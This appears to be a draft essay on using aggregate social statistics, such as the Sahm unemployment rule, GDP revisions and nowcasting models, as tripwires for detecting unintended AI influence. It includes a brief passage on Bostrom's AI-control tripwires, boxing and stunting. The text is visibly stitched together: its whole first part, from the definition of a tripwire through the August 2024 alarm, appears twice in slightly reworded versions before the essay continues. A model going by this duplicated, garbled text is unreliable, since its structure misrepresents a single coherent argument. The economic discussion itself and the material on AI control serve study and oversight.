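# Aggregate Social Statistics as Tripwires for Unintended AI Influence

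## What a statistical tripwire is and how one is judged

Aggregate statistics are figures that describe a whole society. Governments, central banks and research institutes publish them on national output, unemployment, prices, births, suicides and even how often writers use a given word. A statistical tripwire is an alarm based on such a figure. Somebody decides in advance how far the figure may stray from its expected course, and commits to a definite action if it strays further. Economists have built alarms of this kind for recessions. The same method could in principle signal that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or AI in general, is changing how people work, buy, talk or live in ways nobody intended.

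Statistical tripwires are attractive because they don't require access to the AI. A company may keep its test results private, and a chatbot's conversations may together change what millions of people do even if it behaves well in each one. If the change is large enough, it shows up in national statistics anyway. But unemployment and prices move every month for hundreds of reasons, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

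A tripwire has four parts. The indicator is a statistic measured regularly and in the same way each time. The baseline is an estimate of what the indicator would have been without the AI. It is usually the weakest part because nobody can observe it directly, so analysts have to substitute last year's value, a trend line, or a similar group of people whom the AI did not reach. The threshold is the gap between indicator and baseline that triggers the response. The response is the required action, such as an inquiry, a payment, or a pause in the use of the system.

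A dashboard shows the indicators but leaves viewers to choose the baseline, the threshold and the response. This lets a minister who dislikes a reading nearly always find a special cause for it. It also lets a critic with forty charts pick out one that looks alarming, as there nearly always is one. The second problem affects any scheme that watches many series at once, such as the Stanford Takeoff Tracker with its twelve. Fixing the baseline, threshold and response before the data arrive prevents both explaining readings away and picking out alarming ones.

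In AI safety, "tripwire" usually has a narrower meaning, a test on the model rather than on society. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word in *Superintelligence* (2014) for mechanisms that automatically detect and react to a failure of containment or an attempt to break it. He grouped tripwires with other controls on the AI itself, including boxing, which confines the system to a place where it can do no harm, and stunting, which limits its abilities. *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on the book, objects that such controls only stall a dangerous AI, because a less careful developer's unconstrained system can overtake the controlled one. Social statistics partly avoid this objection because they also cover the effects of the careless developer's system. But they can detect an effect only after it has reached the public, whereas developers can test a model before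 release.

It also matters whether a tripwire is meant to detect the influence of one AI system or of AI as a whole. For one system, such as a pricing program, the baseline is a world in which every other AI is still running, so the effect is likely to be small. But the system has a launch date and a list of users, so analysts can compare outcomes before and after launch, and between users and non-users. AI as a whole should have a larger effect, but it has no launch date and spreads over years through nearly every trade, leaving few unaffected groups for comparison. An operator can switch off one program within hours, but nobody can switch off AI in general, so the response would have to be something like a law, a tax or a relief payment.

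### Four criteria for an alarm

The false-alarm rate is how often the indicator crosses the threshold when nothing has happened. Detection power is the chance that a real effect of a given size makes the indicator cross it. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a designer has to accept more false alarms to detect more real effects.

Suppose that the gap between indicator and baseline varies randomly from month to month, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A threshold of 1.64σ then gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. A real effect must be about 2.49σ to cross that threshold 80% of the time, because it needs 1.64σ to reach the threshold and another 0.84σ so that random variation pulls the gap back below it in only one month in five. This is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect that can be reliably distinguished from noise. If σ were 0.1 percentage points for US unemployment,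 the minimum detectable effect would be a quarter of a point, or about 420,000 people in a labour force of about 170 million. An AI system that put 100,000 people out of work would trigger the alarm in roughly one month in seven, compared with one month in twenty if there were no effect.

Detection delay is the time from the start of the effect to the alarm. It includes the weeks or months that a statistical office takes to collect, publish and revise the figures. Averaging over several months reduces noise and therefore false alarms, but it lengthens the delay.

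The last criterion is attribution: showing that AI, or one AI system, caused the change. A tripwire can score well on the other three and fail here completely, because crossing a line is the same event whatever pushed the number over it. (All four criteria take honest figures for granted, which is a separate problem.)

### The Sahm rule

Recessions illustrate these criteria well because they have long records and official dates. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, sets those dates, and it is deliberately slow. Michaillat (2025), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, calculates that since 1980 the committee has announced recessions an average of 6.3 months after they began. It took eleven months to announce the recession that began in January 2008.

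That is too late for anyone who wants to send out money while it can still soften the fall. Claudia Sahm, in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019), written while Sahm was an economist at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, proposed a payment to every adult that would start by itself. The trigger has since become known as the Sahm rule. Let u(t) be the unemployment rate in month t, in per cent. First take the three-month average:

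ū(t) = [u(t) + u(t−1) + u(t−2)] / 3

Then subtract the lowest such average of the previous twelve months:

S(t) = ū(t) − min{ū(t−1), ū(t−2), …, ū(t−12)}

The rule triggers when S(t) reaches 0.50 percentage points. In the original proposal, the government would then pay out 0.7% of gross domestic product (GDP), and again the next year if unemployment had risen by 2 percentage points or more. Sahm also allowed for a softer version in which the trigger only forces a vote in Congress.

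The rule has all four parts of a tripwire, and Sahm gives reasons for most of them. The three-month average smooths out random monthly movement and so avoids payments outside recessions. The rule measures a rise rather than a level because the unemployment rate of a healthy economy drifts over the decades. Unemployment is a better indicator than GDP because statisticians publish each month's figure at the start of the next month and hardly revise it, while they publish GDP late and revise it often. Sahm notes that financial-market indicators produce more false alarms. But the baseline is crude. It assumes that unemployment would have stayed at its recent low without a recession, so anything else that raises unemployment also counts towards the alarm.

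Using only the figures that policymakers had at the time, Sahm finds that the trigger would have fired early in each of the six recessions from 1973 to 2008, on average within three months of the start. In April 2008, the three-month average of the unemployment rate was 5.0%, exactly half a percentage point above its low of a year before. The government would have paid out about $100 billion, with a single person receiving around $500, eight months before the official announcement of the recession.

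Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, extend the test in both directions and find that from 1960 to 2022 the rule caught all nine recessions and raised no false alarms. This record is impressive, but the threshold of 0.5 is the lowest value that gives no false alarms over those same years. There was no margin, because the indicator touched 0.5 in June 2003 without a recession. Nine recessions is also a small sample, since a rule that detects only 72% of recessions would still catch all nine about one time in twenty.

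The indicator's record is worse before 1960. In 1959 it reached 0.6 without a recession, although one began six months later. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) lists another false alarm in 1947. In 1934 the indicator climbed to nearly 4 points in the middle of a recovery. Michaillat and Saez point out that no choice of threshold can fix this, because a threshold above 4 would miss most recessions, including that of 1990, when the indicator peaked at 1.5. Michaillat later tried 4,356 ways of smoothing and scaling the unemployment rate. None of them detected every recession between 1929 and 2025 without a false alarm, but some combinations of unemployment and job vacancies did.

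The rule is weaker still in other countries. OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) reports a test in 32 countries, each with a threshold fitted to its own history. The rule caught about two thirds of recessions early, and about a third of its signals were false.

### The alarm of August 2024

On 2 August 2024 the US government reported that unemployment had risen from 4.1% in June to 4.3% in July. The official series, Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, had already risen from 0.30 in March to 0.43 in June, and the July figure took it to 0.53. *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) reports that the S&P 500 fell 1.8% that day. Sahm told the reporter, "I am not concerned that, at this moment, we are in a recession", and said that the rule might not mean what it had before, because people had left the labour force during the pandemic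 and immigrants had recently been joining it.

This is a real case of the attribution problem. Unemployment rises when firms lay people off, but also when more people start looking for work than firms can take on at once, and 420,000 people had entered the labour force that July. A few days before the alarm, Fortune (2024) quoted Sahm giving the same warning, that the rule was "likely overstating the labor market's weakening". The formula doesn't distinguish between the two causes. In ordinary recessions it doesn't need to. The 2008 alarm followed a banking crisis and the 2020 alarm followed a virus, and giving households money is a sensible response to both. But the payment only makes sense if the problem is a shortage of demand. A wrong diagnosis would matter far more for an AI tripwire that switches off a particular system, because it would switch off the wrong one.

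Even the date of the alarm depended on rounding. The official series uses unemployment rates rounded to one decimal place. With unrounded rates, Michaillat and Saez get 0.49 for July, just under the 0.5 threshold, and 0.54 for August. Employ America, a research group, complained that people were treating one side of 0.5 as safe and the other as dangerous. Michaillat and Saez proposed an indicator that requires unemployment to rise and vacancies to fall, and that has two thresholds instead of a single cutoff. Below 0.3 there is no signal, above 0.8 a recession is certain, and in between the probability rises linearly. The indicator's August 2024 reading was 0.54, which gives a recession probability of (0.54 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3), or 48%. But the upper threshold was based on the years after 1960. When they included recessions since 1929, they had to lower it to 0.6, which raised the probability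 for the same reading to 80%.

No recession came, and Michaillat now counts 2023–2024 as a slowdown that both Sahm's rule and the vacancy rule wrongly flagged as a recession. If Sahm's proposed payments had been law, the false alarm would have cost 0.7% of GDP, roughly 200 billion dollars. Such a law was plausible. On the day of the jobs report, the think tank AEI (2024) pointed to several bills in Congress that would have started stimulus benefits immediately at the unemployment rate of the time. Proposed safety nets that start when AI destroys jobs would run the same risk of paying out on a false alarm.

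The Federal Reserve cut interest rates that autumn, and Fortune (2025) gives the cuts part of the credit for avoiding a recession. If that is right, what looks like a false alarm was partly a warning that people heeded. Any tripwire with an effective response will have this problem, because a warning that prevents harm looks the same in the statistics as a false alarm. I would not give this explanation much weight here, given what Sahm said at the time about labour supply.

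## What a statistical tripwire is and how one is judged

Governments, central banks and research institutes publish aggregate statistics, figures that describe a whole society, such as national output, unemployment, prices, births, suicides, or how often writers use a given word. A statistical tripwire uses such a figure as an alarm. Somebody decides in advance how far the figure may stray from its expected course, and commits to a definite action if it strays further. Economists have built alarms of this kind for recessions. The same method could in principle warn that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or AI in general, is changing how people work, buy, talk or live in ways nobody intended.

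Statistical tripwires are attractive because they don't require access to the AI. A company may keep its test results private, and a chatbot that behaves well in every conversation may still change what millions of people do through the conversations' combined effect. If the change is large enough, it shows up in national statistics. But unemployment and prices move every month for hundreds of reasons, most of them unrelated to AI.

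A tripwire has four parts. The indicator is a figure that somebody measures regularly and in the same way each time. The baseline is an estimate of what the indicator would have been without the AI. It is usually the weakest part because nobody can observe that value, so analysts have to substitute last year's value, a trend line, or the figure for a similar group of people whom the AI did not reach. The threshold is the gap between indicator and baseline that triggers the response. The response is what has to happen next, such as an inquiry, a payment, or a pause in the use of the system.

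A dashboard shows indicators but leaves viewers to choose the baseline, the threshold and the response. A minister who dislikes a reading can then nearly always find a special cause for it, and a critic with forty charts can nearly always find one that looks alarming. The second problem affects any scheme with many series, such as the Stanford Takeoff Tracker, which covers twelve. Making all three choices before the data arrive prevents both problems.

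In AI safety, "tripwire" usually has a narrower meaning, a test on the model rather than on society. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word in *Superintelligence* (2014) for mechanisms that automatically detect and react to a failure of containment, or an attempted one. He grouped tripwires with other controls on the AI itself, including boxing, which confines the system to a place where it can do no harm, and stunting, which limits its abilities. *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on the book, raises the objection that such controls only delay a dangerous AI, because a less careful developer's unconstrained system can overtake the controlled one. This objection applies only partly to social statistics, since they also cover the effects of the less careful developer's system. But they show an effect only after it has reached the public, whereas a model can be tested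 before release.

It also matters whether the tripwire is meant to detect the influence of one AI system or of AI as a whole. If the target is one system, such as a pricing program, the baseline is a world in which every other AI is still running, so the effect is likely to be small. But the system has a launch date and a list of users, so analysts can compare before with after and users with non-users. AI as a whole should have a larger effect, but it has no launch date, and it spreads over years through nearly every trade, leaving few untouched groups for comparison. An operator can switch off one program in an afternoon, but nobody can switch off AI in general, so the response would have to be something like a law, a tax or a relief payment.

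### Four criteria for an alarm

The false-alarm rate is how often the indicator crosses the threshold when there is no real effect. Detection power is the chance that it crosses when there is a real effect of a given size. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a designer has to weigh greater detection power against more false alarms.

Suppose the gap between indicator and baseline varies randomly from month to month, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A threshold of 1.64σ then gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. A real effect has to be about 2.49σ to cross that threshold 80% of the time, because it needs a margin of roughly 0.84σ above the threshold to limit misses to one month in five. This 2.49σ is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect that can be reliably distinguished from noise. If σ were 0.1 percentage points for US unemployment, the minimum detectable effect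 would be about 0.25 percentage points, or some 420,000 people in a labour force of about 170 million. An AI system that put 100,000 people out of work would set off the alarm in roughly one month in seven, compared with one in twenty if there were no effect.

Detection delay is the time from the start of the effect to the alarm. It includes the weeks or months that a statistical office needs to collect, publish and revise the figures. Averaging over several months reduces noise and therefore false alarms, but lengthens the delay.

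The last criterion is attribution: showing that AI, or one AI system, caused the change. A tripwire can score well on the other three and fail here completely, because crossing a line is the same event whatever pushed the number over it. (All four criteria take honest figures for granted, which is a separate problem.)

### The Sahm rule

Recessions illustrate these criteria well because they have long records and an official body decides when they began. In the United States, that body is a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, and it is deliberately slow. Michaillat (2025) calculates in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* that since 1980 the committee has announced recessions an average of 6.3 months after they began. It took eleven months to announce the recession that began in January 2008.

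That is too late for anyone who wants to send out money while it can still soften the fall. In 2019 Claudia Sahm, in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, proposed a payment to every adult that would start by itself. Sahm was then an economist at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and economists now call the trigger the Sahm rule. Let u(t) be the unemployment rate in month t, in per cent. First take the three-month average:

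ū(t) = [u(t) + u(t−1) + u(t−2)] / 3

Then subtract the lowest such average of the previous twelve months:

S(t) = ū(t) − min{ū(t−1), ū(t−2), …, ū(t−12)}

The alarm goes off when S(t) reaches 0.50 percentage points. In the original proposal, the government would then pay out 0.7% of gross domestic product (GDP), and it would pay again the next year if unemployment had risen by 2 percentage points or more. Sahm also allowed for a version in which the trigger only starts a vote in Congress.

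The rule has all four parts of a tripwire, and Sahm gives reasons for most of them. The three-month average smooths out random monthly movement and so avoids payments outside recessions. The rule measures a rise rather than a level because the unemployment rate of a healthy economy drifts over the decades. Unemployment is a better indicator than GDP because each month's figure comes out at the start of the next and statisticians hardly revise it, while GDP figures arrive late and are often revised. Sahm notes that financial-market indicators tend to produce more false alarms. The baseline is crude, though. Using it means assuming that unemployment would have stayed at its recent low without a recession, so anything else that raises unemployment also counts towards the alarm.

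Using only the figures that policymakers had at the time, Sahm finds that the trigger would have fired early in each of the six recessions that began between 1973 and 2008, on average within three months of the start. In April 2008 the three-month average of the unemployment rate was 5.0%, half a point above its low of a year before. The trigger would have fired then, eight months before the NBER announced the recession, and the government would have sent out about 100 billion dollars, or around 500 dollars for a single person.

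Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, find that from 1960 to 2022 the rule caught all nine recessions and raised no false alarms. This is impressive, but less so than it sounds. The threshold of 0.5 is the lowest that gives no false alarms over those same years, because the indicator touched 0.5 in June 2003 without a recession. Nine recessions are also a small sample. A rule with a true detection rate of only 72% would still catch all nine about one time in twenty.

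The indicator's record is worse before 1960. In 1959 it reached 0.6 without a recession, although one began six months later. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) lists another false alarm in 1947. In 1934 the indicator climbed to nearly 4 points with no recession under way. Michaillat and Saez point out that no threshold can fix this, because one above 4 would miss many real recessions, including that of 1990, when the indicator peaked at 1.5. Michaillat later tried 4,356 ways of smoothing and scaling the unemployment rate. None separated every recession from every non-recession between 1929 and 2025, but some combinations of unemployment and job vacancies did.

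The rule is even weaker abroad. OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) describes a test of it in 32 countries, with a separate threshold for each. The rule caught about two thirds of recessions early, and about a third of its signals were false.

### The alarm of August 2024

On 2 August 2024 the US government reported that unemployment had risen from 4.1% in June to 4.3% in July. The official series, Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, rose from 0.30 in March to 0.43 in June and 0.53 in July. *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) reports that the S&P 500 share index fell 1.8% that day. Sahm told the reporter, "I am not concerned that, at this moment, we are in a recession", and said that the rule might not mean what it had before, because people had dropped out of the labour force and immigrants had recently been joining it.

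This is the attribution problem in a real case. Unemployment rises when firms lay people off, but also when more people start looking for work than firms can take on at once, and 420,000 people had entered the labour force that July. A few days before the alarm, Fortune (2024) quoted Sahm giving the same warning, that the rule was "likely overstating the labor market's weakening". The formula doesn't distinguish between the two causes. In ordinary recessions it doesn't need to, because the 2008 alarm came with a financial crisis and the 2020 alarm with a virus, and giving households money is a sensible response to both. But the payment only makes sense if the problem is a shortage of demand. An AI tripwire that responds by switching off a particular system would be far more vulnerable to misattribution, since a wrong diagnosis would mean switching off the wrong system.

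Even the month of the alarm depended on rounding. The official series uses unemployment rates rounded to one decimal place. With unrounded rates, Michaillat and Saez get 0.49 for July, just under the 0.5 line, and 0.54 for August. Employ America, a research group, complained that people were treating one side of 0.5 as safe and the other as dangerous. Michaillat and Saez's own indicator avoids this by using two thresholds. It requires unemployment to rise and vacancies to fall. Below 0.3 there is no signal, above 0.8 a recession is certain, and in between the probability rises in a straight line. The August 2024 reading of this indicator was also 0.54, which gives a recession probability of (0.54 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3), or 48%. But they based the upper threshold on the years after 1960. When they added the recessions since 1929, they had to lower it to 0.6, which raised the probability for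 the same reading to 80%.

No recession came, and Michaillat now counts 2023–2024 as a slowdown that falsely triggered both Sahm's rule and the vacancy rule. If Sahm's payments had been law, the false alarm would have cost 0.7% of GDP, roughly 200 billion dollars. On the day of the jobs report, the think tank AEI (2024) pointed to several bills in Congress that would have started stimulus benefits at once at that level of unemployment. Safety nets that start when AI destroys jobs would also risk paying out on a false alarm.

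It may not have been entirely a false alarm. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates that autumn, and Fortune (2025) credits the cuts with helping to prevent a recession. If that is right, what looks like an error was partly a warning that people heeded. Any tripwire that prompts an effective response will have this problem, because a success and a false alarm look much the same in the statistics. In this case, the response probably doesn't fully explain why no recession came, given how much of the rise in unemployment came from people joining the labour force.

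The rule again came close to triggering in late 2025. A 43-day government shutdown left October without an unemployment figure, the first such gap in more than 70 years according to The Fiscal Times' *Unemployment Rate Hits a 4-Year High* (2025). The formula needs three consecutive months of data, so strictly there was no reading for November. Econbrowser's *A Conjectured Sahm Index for November* used interpolation to estimate it at 0.43. By January 2026, Sahm was warning policymakers not to rely too heavily on the rule, according to Pringle's *I just don’t have a good feeling about this* (2026). Firms were laying off few workers but also hiring few, which is bad for anyone looking for work but may never push the reading up to the half-point threshold. Sahm did not think AI explained this pattern. The reading in her series had fallen to 0.07 by June 2026.

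### Why an alarm for a rare event is usually wrong

Take an imaginary tripwire that sounds respectable. The event it is meant to catch has a 1% chance of happening in any month, the detection power is 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The alarm goes off. How likely is it that the event has really happened? Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer:

P(event | alarm) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.008 / 0.0575 ≈ 14%

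It is easier to see with whole months. In 1,000 months there are about 10 events, and the tripwire catches 8. There are also 990 quiet months, and 5% of those is about 50 false alarms. So 8 alarms out of 58 are real. More power barely helps: at 100% the answer only rises to 17%. What matters is the false-alarm rate, and lowering it means raising the threshold, which costs power. With the same bell-curve noise as before, and an effect of 2.49σ, the trade looks like this:

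| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection power | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64σ | 5% | 80% | 14% |
| 2.33σ | 1% | 56% | 36% |
| 3.09σ | 0.1% | 27% | 73% |

The last row is an alarm that people could mostly believe, and it misses nearly three events out of four.

The 1% figure is plausible. Nine US recessions began in the 756 months from 1960 to 2022, or 1.2% a month. At that frequency, a rule that catches two thirds of recessions, like the one in the OECD countries, could raise a false alarm only about once in twenty years and still have a third of its signals be false.

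A second, independent alarm would raise the probability that the alarm is real from 14% to 72%, but two alarms are seldom independent. Successive readings of the Sahm indicator share two of their three months of data, and two different indicators may both be reacting to the same strike or the same shift in immigration. An easier remedy is to match the response to the probability that the alarm is real. At 14%, acting is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents when the alarm is real is more than about six times the harm it does when the alarm is false. An inquiry could easily meet that condition, but an automatic shutdown of a widely used system might not.

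Analysts can measure the false-alarm rate of a tripwire for AI influence by using decades of figures from before modern AI to see how often an indicator crosses a line on its own. They can't measure detection power the same way because there are no past episodes to check against, so they have to assume how large the effect would be and how fast it would arrive. The monthly chance of the event is also unknown. With the same 80% detection power and 5% false-alarm rate, a person who puts that chance at one in a thousand should be less than 2% confident that an alarm is real, while a person who puts it at one in ten should be 64% confident. They could therefore disagree about whether to act even if they agree on every number in the series.

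## Nowcasting GDP and influenza: reading a statistic before it is published

GDP is the broadest measure of an economy, but it comes out too late for a rule like Sahm's. Economists can shorten the wait with a nowcast, which is an estimate of an unpublished figure based on figures that are already out. They have been nowcasting GDP for decades, and Google tried the same with influenza from 2008. Both efforts have long enough records to show how much time a nowcast saves and how much less accurate it is than the published figure.

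### The GDP calendar

Suppose an AI system begins to affect US output on 1 January. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles GDP, publishes its "advance" estimate for January to March at the end of April, so the first GDP figure that could show the effect arrives after about four months. BEA bases that estimate on partial data and fills the gaps with trend projections. It publishes a second estimate at the end of May and a third at the end of June. Every September, BEA revises several past years at once. *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (BEA, 2026) announced an update for 30 September covering every quarter back to the start of 2021. About every five years, BEA also publishes a comprehensive update, which changes definitions and methods as well as data.

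BEA states quarterly growth as an annual rate, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023) gives the average revision, ignoring its direction, as 0.5 percentage points from the advance to the second estimate, 0.6 points from the advance to the third, and about 1.2 points from the advance to the latest available figure. *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) gives the average revision to the latest figure for 1999 to 2022 as 1.21 points for the advance estimate and 1.19 for the third. Waiting two more months for the third estimate therefore brings a user hardly any closer to the figure BEA eventually settles on.

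Nobody observes true GDP, so nobody can say how far any of these figures is from it. BEA can only check whether its successive estimates agree. The early estimates correctly show whether the economy grew or shrank about 95% of the time, but they correctly place growth above, near or below its trend only about 78% of the time. Single revisions can be large. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports that BEA raised growth for the third quarter of 2026 by 0.9 points in a single month. The new figure was 4.3% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). In the first quarter of 2026, the third estimate was half a point above the second, mainly because imports turned out lower (BEA, 2026).

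Revisions alone limit how small an effect a GDP tripwire can detect. Fixler and colleagues put the standard deviation of revisions to the advance estimate at 1.56 percentage points. With the 5% false-alarm rate and 80% detection power used earlier, the minimum detectable effect is 2.49 times that, or 3.9 percentage points of annualised growth, which is about 1% of the quarter's GDP. The true minimum is higher because this calculation ignores ordinary variation in growth.

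Job figures come out sooner, but they are also revised. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts payroll jobs through a monthly survey of employers. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, notes that the November 2026 report showed a loss of 6,000 jobs and revised earlier months down by 78,000. Once a year, BLS checks the survey against much fuller records. Continuum Economics' *Preview* of September 2025 reports that year's preliminary result as 911,000 fewer jobs, or 0.6%, than the survey had shown. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, describes "revisions to revisions", in which a later quarterly count can change the expected correction before BLS makes it.

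A statistic can also mislead because its past values are not revised. BLS adopts new population estimates each January but leaves the previous years' household-survey figures unchanged. In the published figures, the labour force in November 2026 was a million smaller than a year earlier. Berger finds that it grew by 337,000 in an experimental BLS series that applies the new population estimates to earlier periods. The change in population estimates could therefore have set off a tripwire on the published series.

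### How a factor model works

The standard nowcasting method comes from *Nowcasting* by Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007; journal version 2008). They used about 200 monthly US series, including industrial production, employment, prices and business surveys, which arrive in 35 separate releases each month. Such data are hard to use partly because there are more series than quarters of GDP to fit them to. The series also end at different dates, which the paper calls a "jagged edge". On any given day, the surveys already cover this month, while industrial production stops at last month and other series stop earlier.

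They deal with the number of series by assuming that most of them rise and fall together, so that a few unobserved common factors can stand in for all 200. Let x_i(t) be series i in month t. The model is

x_i(t) = μ_i + λ_i1 f_1(t) + … + λ_ir f_r(t) + ξ_i(t)

Here μ_i is the series' average, the f's are the factors, and each λ is a loading, which measures how strongly the series moves with a factor. The last term, ξ_i(t), is noise that belongs to that series alone. Giannone and colleagues use two factors. A second equation describes how the factors, collected in a list F(t), carry over from month to month, with u(t) standing for new shocks:

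F(t) = A F(t−1) + B u(t)

To estimate all this, they first cut the table back to the last month for which every series has a value. From this complete block they extract principal components, the weighted averages of the series that capture the most shared movement, and use them to estimate the loadings and the matrices A and B. Then they bring back the jagged edge and run a Kalman filter, a procedure that alternates between predicting and correcting. It predicts this month's factors from last month's, uses the factors to predict each series, and corrects the factors when a real figure turns out differently. A figure that hasn't come out yet enters with infinite noise, which gives it no weight. (Strictly, they use a Kalman smoother, which also goes back and corrects the earlier months.) Finally, they regress past GDP growth on the factors and apply the result to the current quarter:

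ŷ = α + β′F̂

Suppose the model has one factor, currently estimated at 0 with a variance of 1, and a new release has a loading of 1 and a noise variance of 3. The filter gives the surprise a weight of 1 / (1 + 3), or a quarter. If the figure comes in 2 units below its prediction, the estimate of the factor falls by 0.5, and its variance falls from 1 to 0.75. With a β of 2, the GDP nowcast drops by 1 point. If the figure had matched its prediction, the nowcast would not have changed, even if the figure was bad.

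Only the unexpected part of a release changes the estimate, so the order of releases matters a great deal. Giannone and colleagues found that the largest gain in precision came from a block of releases that included the Philadelphia Fed's business survey, which provides the first data each month about that month. Industrial production added almost nothing, although it sounds far more solid, because earlier releases had already provided the same information.

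The test covered the ten years from 1995 to 2004. In the first month of a quarter, the model did worse than an assumption of average growth. It began to beat that assumption only with the employment report at the start of the second month, about five weeks into the quarter. BEA's advance estimate arrives about twelve weeks after that, so the model could shorten the wait by at most about twelve weeks. For quarters after the current one, neither the model nor a panel of professional forecasters beat the assumption of average growth. The test was also slightly easier than real-time forecasting, because it used data as they stood in March 2005, after years of revisions that no forecaster at the time could have seen.

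### Errors in New York and Atlanta

The New York Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, runs a descendant of this model. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes the current version, which uses 35 data series and has separate factors for the whole economy, surveys, prices and the labour market. The bank updates it every Friday.

The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow instead imitates BEA's procedure. According to Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026), the model forecasts 13 components of GDP separately and adds them up. For each component, a "bridge equation" links the quarterly figure to the monthly data that BEA will use for it, and a factor model fills in the months that are still missing. Some components have no good monthly data, so the model also makes a forecast from past quarterly GDP alone. According to slides from a webinar of TABE (2021), a Canadian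 economists' association, GDPNow then averages the two forecasts by past accuracy, and the monthly data generally gain weight as the quarter goes on. The component method is useful for a tripwire because it shows whether housing, trade or consumer spending caused a drop in the total, which is a first step towards attribution.

The errors below are root mean squared errors in percentage points, measured against the advance estimate. The New York errors are square roots of the mean squared errors that Almuzara and colleagues report.

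| Model and quarters covered | Two months before the advance estimate | One month before | Last nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed, 2006–2019 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| New York Fed, late 2020 to early 2023 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| GDPNow, 2011–2025 | – | – | 1.2 |

The New York figures come from rerunning the 2023 model on the data available at each past date, so they benefit somewhat from hindsight. Even so, errors roughly doubled after the pandemic, and the last month of data no longer reduced them. In the first quarter of 2022, the final nowcast was 4.1% growth, but BEA then announced a 1.4% fall. GDPNow did no better, with its average error rising from about 0.5 points in the five and a half years before the pandemic to 1.9 points afterwards (Atlanta Fed, 2022). The average error of forecasters surveyed by the Wall Street Journal also rose, from about 0.5 points to 1.7, so the economy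 itself had become harder to forecast.

An alarm that uses the New York nowcast can sound two months earlier but is less sensitive, because it is subject to the nowcast's error as well as the later revisions to the advance estimate. If the two are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(1.48² + 1.56²), or about 2.15 points, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 3.9 to 5.4 points. An effect of 4 points, which would be visible in the published figure, would often go unnoticed in the nowcast.

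Nowcasting helps most with sudden, large changes. In recessions the New York model cuts the mean squared error by about 90% compared with assuming average growth, while in expansions it does little better than that assumption. This makes it more useful to a central bank that fears a crash than for detecting a technology that adds a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth.

Nowcasts can be badly wrong even in a crash. In the reconstruction for spring 2020, the nowcast for second-quarter growth fell from 1.4% to −2.2% at the start of April, to −16.4% after two business surveys, and to −143.1% in May after the April job figures. An annual rate below −100% is impossible, because it would mean negative output. The last nowcast was −36.4%, close to BEA's advance estimate of −32.9%. The range meant to contain the true figure 68% of the time stayed only a few points wide throughout, reaching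 6.5 points after the April re-estimation. The model also had help that no real-time user would have had, because its designers knew by 2023 what had happened and had added a special COVID factor, active only from March to September 2020.

### The gold imports of early 2025

The clearest recent case of a nowcast misled by something new began when a rumour of tariffs led people with gold abroad to start moving it to the United States before any tariff could apply. Pendered (2025), in *GDPNow*, puts normal gold imports at 1 to 4 billion dollars a month. They rose to more than 13 billion in December 2024 and almost 34 billion in January 2025.

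Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending and subtracting imports, because imports are produced abroad. An imported car is counted once as spending and subtracted once as an import, so it adds nothing to GDP. A gold bar moved between vaults in London and New York is not consumption or investment, so BEA leaves it out of imports as well. GDPNow's code subtracted it like any other import, even though it had not been counted as spending.

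GDPNow fell from +2.3% to −1.5% in a week after an early report on January's goods trade came out on 28 February 2025. The report didn't reveal the reason, a surge in gold imports, because it grouped gold bars with industrial supplies. *The Switch* (Higgins 2025) explains that the line for gold looked unremarkable even in the full trade report of 6 March, because most of the bars were counted as "finished metal shapes". Higgins, who built GDPNow, reports having trouble spotting the surge in the official data. A separate BEA table, published later the same morning, did show it. Swiss customs figures, which often come out a week or more before the first US trade report, had shown it earlier still. Swiss gold exports to the United States had risen from under 400 million dollars a month in early 2024 to 17.2 billion in January 2025.

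The size of the error can be estimated from gold imports, which averaged 29.1 billion dollars a month in January and February. If March had matched that average, imports for the quarter would have run 22.2 billion a month above the previous quarter, or about 266 billion a year. That is roughly 0.9% of US GDP. Because growth is reported at an annual rate, a quarterly drop of that size lowers it by about four times as much, or 3.6 percentage points. The actual gap between the model's estimates with and without gold was a little over half of this, partly because GDPNow forecast lower gold imports for March.

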